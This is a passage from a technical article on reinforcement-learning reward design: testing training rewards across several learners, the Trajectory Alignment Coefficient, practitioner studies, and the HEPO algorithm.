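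With two definitions, a fair ablation becomes possible, though an expensive one. Each version of the algorithm gets its own training reward, found with the same amount of tuning. An ordinary ablation with ten seeds per version takes 20 training runs. If the team also tries 20 training rewards per version, with three seeds each, and then retrains the winners with ten new seeds, it needs

2 × (20 × 3 + 10) = 140 runs

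Training both versions directly on the task reward is a check that takes fewer runs, adding only 20. If removing the component still lowers performance, the tuned reward can't be the only cause. This check works only when at least one version can learn from the task reward, and often neither can on a real robot task with a sparse reward.

Treating the reward as a hyperparameter also means tuning it jointly with the other hyperparameters, as Dierkes and colleagues recommend. These practices don't prevent a training reward from overfitting to one learner, but readers of the paper will know that they are free to replace it.

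### Testing over several learners

A designer who wants a training reward that other people can use has to test it with other learners. Muslimani and colleagues did this for their 2025 study to reduce the risk that a reward looked good by chance or because of one lucky setting. Their tabular learners needed 540 runs for each reward, which is practical when the learner is a small table of numbers. Neural networks are slower to train. At the speeds Booth and colleagues measured, training DDQN, PPO and A2C ten times on each of their 107 rewards takes about 330 hours on one machine.

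Testing only a shortlist keeps the cost down. A workable protocol might look like this:

1. Before tuning, write down the task reward and its discount factor. Choose three algorithms and two internal discount factors, which makes six learning contexts, and set a fourth algorithm aside.
2. Tune the reward as usual with one learner. Keep the four best candidates and add the task reward itself as a fifth.
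3. Train agents on all five in all six contexts, with five seeds each. This takes 150 runs.
4. Choose one reward from these results.
5. Retrain agents on the chosen reward and on the task reward with ten new seeds, in the six contexts and with the fourth algorithm at both discount factors. This takes 160 runs.

The new seeds in the last step remove the luck involved in picking a winner, and the fourth algorithm serves as a test set because nobody used it to choose the reward. The whole protocol takes 310 runs, or between 16 and 57 hours at 3 to 11 minutes per run. For a robot task that trains overnight, it would take more than three months on one machine, and few teams will do that to test a reward. The smallest test that separates the reward's effect from the learner's uses two rewards, two learners and five seeds, or 20 runs.

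The fourth step hides a decision about what "best" means. Here are invented scores for two candidates.

| Reward | DDQN | PPO | A2C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 150 | 90 | 20 | 87 | 20 |
| r₂ | 100 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

r₁ has the higher average score, but r₂ has the better worst case. A2C generally scores lower than the other algorithms, so its results barely affect the average. If we divide each score by the best score either reward achieved with the same algorithm, r₂ has both the higher average (85%, against 78% for r₁) and the better worst case. This kind of rescaling seems sensible whenever the algorithms differ a lot in strength.

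The average suits a team that expects to switch between the learners on its list. The worst case is safer for a reward that others will download, but it depends heavily on the weakest learner and on noise in a single context. If one algorithm can't learn the task, every reward will look equally bad by its worst case. Booth and colleagues avoid this in their hypotheses by assuming that every learner is generally capable of learning. A designer can avoid it by dropping any learner that fails with all five candidate rewards.

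A reward can also overfit to six contexts, though less easily than to one. If all three algorithms come from the same library and share its defaults, testing with them may be closer to testing in one context than in three.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

Some bad rewards can be caught without training any new agents on them. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. The person compares some recorded trajectories, and a program computes the return of each one under the reward and discount factor in question. For every pair the person compared, the program checks whether the trajectory with the higher return is the one the person preferred. The coefficient is

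σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of trajectory pairs whose order the reward and the person agree on, and Q is the number whose order they disagree on. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The measure is Kendall's τ_b again, applied to trajectories instead of rewards.

Knox's driving example makes a small test case, with four options to rank: a successful drive, staying parked, a crash, and the drive that has a 10% chance of ending in a crash. The reward puts that gamble above staying parked. A sensible person would rather stay parked but agrees with the reward on the other five of the six pairs, so

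σ = (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) ≈ 0.67

If the gamble's return were exactly 0, the reward would rank it equal to staying parked, and the coefficient would be 5 / √(6 × 5) ≈ 0.91.

This calculation depends on the discount factor but not on the learning algorithm. For example, the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] worked at γ = 0.99 and failed at γ = 0.5. A person who cares about eating prefers drinking and then eating to staying thirsty. Under this reward, drinking and then eating has the higher return at γ = 0.99 but the lower return at γ = 0.5, so the coefficient for this pair goes from 1 to −1. The person has to rank the trajectories only once, and a designer can then recompute the coefficient in seconds for every discount factor that a user might choose.

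The coefficient can also reveal a problem that a test of validity misses. Under [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1], the optimal behaviour on the small grid is to go and eat, yet tabular learners nearly always failed with it. An agent that stays at the water gets an undiscounted return of up to 40 per episode, while one that eats on 20 steps and is hungry and thirsty for the other 180 gets 20 − 9 = 11. A partly successful agent can therefore get a lower return than one that never eats, even though a learner has to pass through partial success to reach the optimum. Muslimani and colleagues give this sensitivity to intermediate behaviour as an advantage of their measure over checks of the best policy alone.

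The coefficient can't detect the learning problems that a badly chosen scale or constant causes. Like the EPIC distance, it stays the same when a designer multiplies a reward by a positive number, and it also ignores an added constant when all trajectories are equally long. (Potential-based shaping doesn't affect it either, provided that the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.)

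The number of trajectories also affects the scores. In Hungry Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 rewards using small sets of trajectories and compared the results with scores based on 1,200 trajectories. The rank correlation averaged 0.83 for sets of 12 and 0.93 for sets of 25. The researchers recommend recording varied behaviour, for example from half-trained agents. This requires training a few agents at the start, but not one for every candidate reward.

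### Two studies with practitioners

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards on behalf of an imaginary expert, whose ranking of 12 trajectories they could see. Each participant made four choices in each of three conditions. They saw only the two rewards in the first, the rewards and their coefficients in the second, and the rewards, their coefficients and a plot of the rankings in the third. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on average over the 540 runs.

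Participants chose correctly 65% of the time with the rewards alone, 93% with the coefficients added and 95% with the plot as well. Their mental workload ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 3.19, 1.96 and 1.83 respectively. They took about 5.5 minutes with the coefficients and 11 with the rewards alone, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, and it doesn't account for the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

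The choices were easier than they sound, because in 11 of the 12 pairs one reward produced agents that ate on only one or two steps per episode by the end of training, while the other reward's agents averaged about 30 or more. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric itself, so it contained no human mistakes. The study shows that the coefficient helps people reject rewards that fail with many tabular learners, but gives little evidence about whether it helps them choose between two rewards that both work.

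Muslimani and colleagues set a harder task in 2026. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They saw 15 of the 148 pairs of video clips that one of the researchers had judged, and could see the returns their current weights gave to both clips. Six participants, chosen at random, also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained five SAC agents on each final reward and tested them in 125 landings.

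The group with the coefficient produced rewards that led to landings on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the other group (p = 0.042), and reported about 30% less workload. The individual results were less clear-cut than the averages.

| Coefficient of final reward | Participant saw the coefficient | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | no | 0% |
| 0.41 | no | 0% |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% |
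| 0.61 | no | 0% |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | no | 99% |
| 0.68 | no | 0% |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | yes | 99% |

One person accounts for the entire 20% in the group without the coefficient. If that person had been in the other group, the difference would have looked much larger, and one more success among the remaining four would have roughly doubled the average. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

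In the table, all three rewards with coefficients below 0.5 failed completely, while the eight above 0.6 had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. The reward with a coefficient of 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. SAC rarely learned from it, even though it seems a reasonable description of the task. Lunar Lander's own reward has a coefficient of only 0.62 and led to a landing on the pad every time. So a low coefficient is a good reason to discard a reward before spending computation on it, and a high one is a reason to train with it.

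The 2026 study tested every reward only with SAC at γ = 0.99, so it can't show whether rewards designed with the coefficient carry over to other learners better than rewards tuned by trial and error. They may, because participants watched clips of agents trained on other rewards, never on their own weights, and so had little opportunity to fit the weights to SAC's quirks.

### Making the learner less dependent on the reward

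Another approach accepts that the training reward will be flawed and changes the algorithm instead. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, introduced HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization), which uses both of a project's rewards during training. Let J(π) be a policy's expected return under the task reward, and H(π) its expected return under the heuristic reward, their name for the dense reward that a designer writes. HEPO looks for the policy π that maximises

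J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where π_H is a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. The new policy may use the heuristic's hints as long as it does at least as well on the task as an agent that follows them blindly.

In practice, HEPO trains both policies at once. Each collects half of the experience and both learn from all of it. At every step, the main policy receives

(1 + α) × task reward + heuristic reward

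and the program adjusts the weight α, which starts at zero. When the main policy falls behind π_H on the task, α rises, and when it moves ahead, α falls. Suppose that one action earns a task reward of 1 and another earns a heuristic reward of 3. At α = 0 the second looks better, but once α exceeds 2 the first does. A designer who simply adds the two rewards has to find a suitable weight by hand.

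On 29 simulated robotics tasks with carefully engineered rewards, a HEPO run had a 62% chance of beating a PPO run trained on the heuristic reward alone, which is a modest advantage. The gain was larger with rewards written by non-experts. Lee and colleagues had twelve graduate students write rewards by trial and error for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet. One group used HEPO and the other used PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all be specialised for one algorithm. The researchers then trained both algorithms on all 12 final rewards.

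HEPO did clearly better on nine of the 12. On a scale where 1 is PPO's performance with the benchmark's own reward, the middle half of runs averaged 0.94 for HEPO and 0.44 for PPO. Some of the rewards were badly wrong. Two had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Another had a penalty weight of 1, where the benchmark's reward has 7.5.

This experiment's design is close to a direct test of reward overfitting, since it has two algorithms and rewards tuned with each. But the main results don't separate the rewards by the algorithm used to tune them, so they don't show whether PPO did relatively well on the rewards that people had tuned with PPO. The comparison also favors HEPO, which receives the task reward while PPO doesn't. The results for the students' rewards leave out PPO trained on the plain sum of the task reward and the student's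 reward, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from HEPO's constraint.

HEPO still depends on the quality of the heuristic. Across the 12 rewards, its performance correlated at 0.9 with that of PPO trained on the heuristic alone. It also must keep two policies in memory, and Lee and colleagues have no proof that it converges to the best policy. A designer who tunes with an algorithm that tolerates flaws in the reward may never notice them, and anyone who later reuses that reward with ordinary PPO will not be protected from them.

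### Publishing a reward and reusing one

Designers can easily report most of what a later user needs, because they already know which algorithm, settings, discount factor and library version they used for tuning, how long the agents trained, and roughly how many rewards they tried. Publishing the rejected rewards with their scores would also help anyone who wants to infer the designer's intent or whose learner might do better with one of them. Even explicitly separating the shaping from the true reward would be an improvement, since none of the eight driving papers with shaping that Knox examined did so.

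Anyone reusing a published reward should first reproduce the original result with the original learner. If that works but their own learner fails, the evidence from Hungry Thirsty suggests rescaling the reward and adding a constant to it before rewriting any terms. Testing every combination of three multipliers and three constants with five seeds each takes 45 runs. Adding a constant is safe only if all episodes have the same length, and any potential-based shaping has to use the new discount factor. If none of these changes work, the user can treat the old training reward as a first guess and tune a new one against the task reward.

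### Projects without a task metric

Many engineers will object that they have no task reward to write down. Nobody has a formula for a natural walk or a polite merge into traffic, and if they had one, they would already be training on it. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their methods wouldn't readily apply where the metric is hard to specify. The protocol above and HEPO also need an explicit task metric.

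The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient only needs people to say which of two recordings is better, which they can often do even when they can't write a reward formula. In their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues also used rankings to train rewards for "aggressive" and "timid" driving in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where no single number defines either style. People ranked 79 recorded races, which gave 118 pairs, and a program used these to set the weights on overtaking and collisions. The aggressive agents averaged 24 collisions per race and the timid ones about 1. However, the coefficient was a poor guide to this success. It was about −0.27 for the timid rewards, meaning they contradicted the human rankings more often than they agreed with them. The program could change only two weights, which may be why it couldn't do better.

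Knox suggests a way to build a task reward from such judgements. The designer picks the simplest set of outcomes that separate success from failure and finds a per-step version of each that adds up to the right total. The designer then combines them with weights, and adjusts the weights until the reward ranks outcomes and gambles as the designer would. Knox presents this as a sketch and says the field has no established best practices yet. When the robot can't measure an outcome that people value, a person has to keep watching the trained agent.

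The other objection is that a reward that works with one learner may be all a project needs. This is true for a team that will train one controller, install it and never retrain. The reward only has to work with that learner, so 310 runs to show that it also suits A2C would be a waste. The team should still repeat the training with new seeds, because a single success may be due to a lucky seed.

The team should check the reward again when it upgrades its algorithm, trains for longer or gives the code to somebody else. Seo and colleagues' walking robot lost its natural gait after such an upgrade. The team doesn't have to prepare for every possible learner in advance, but it needs to have kept the old reward, the old settings and some recordings of good and bad behaviour to make this check.
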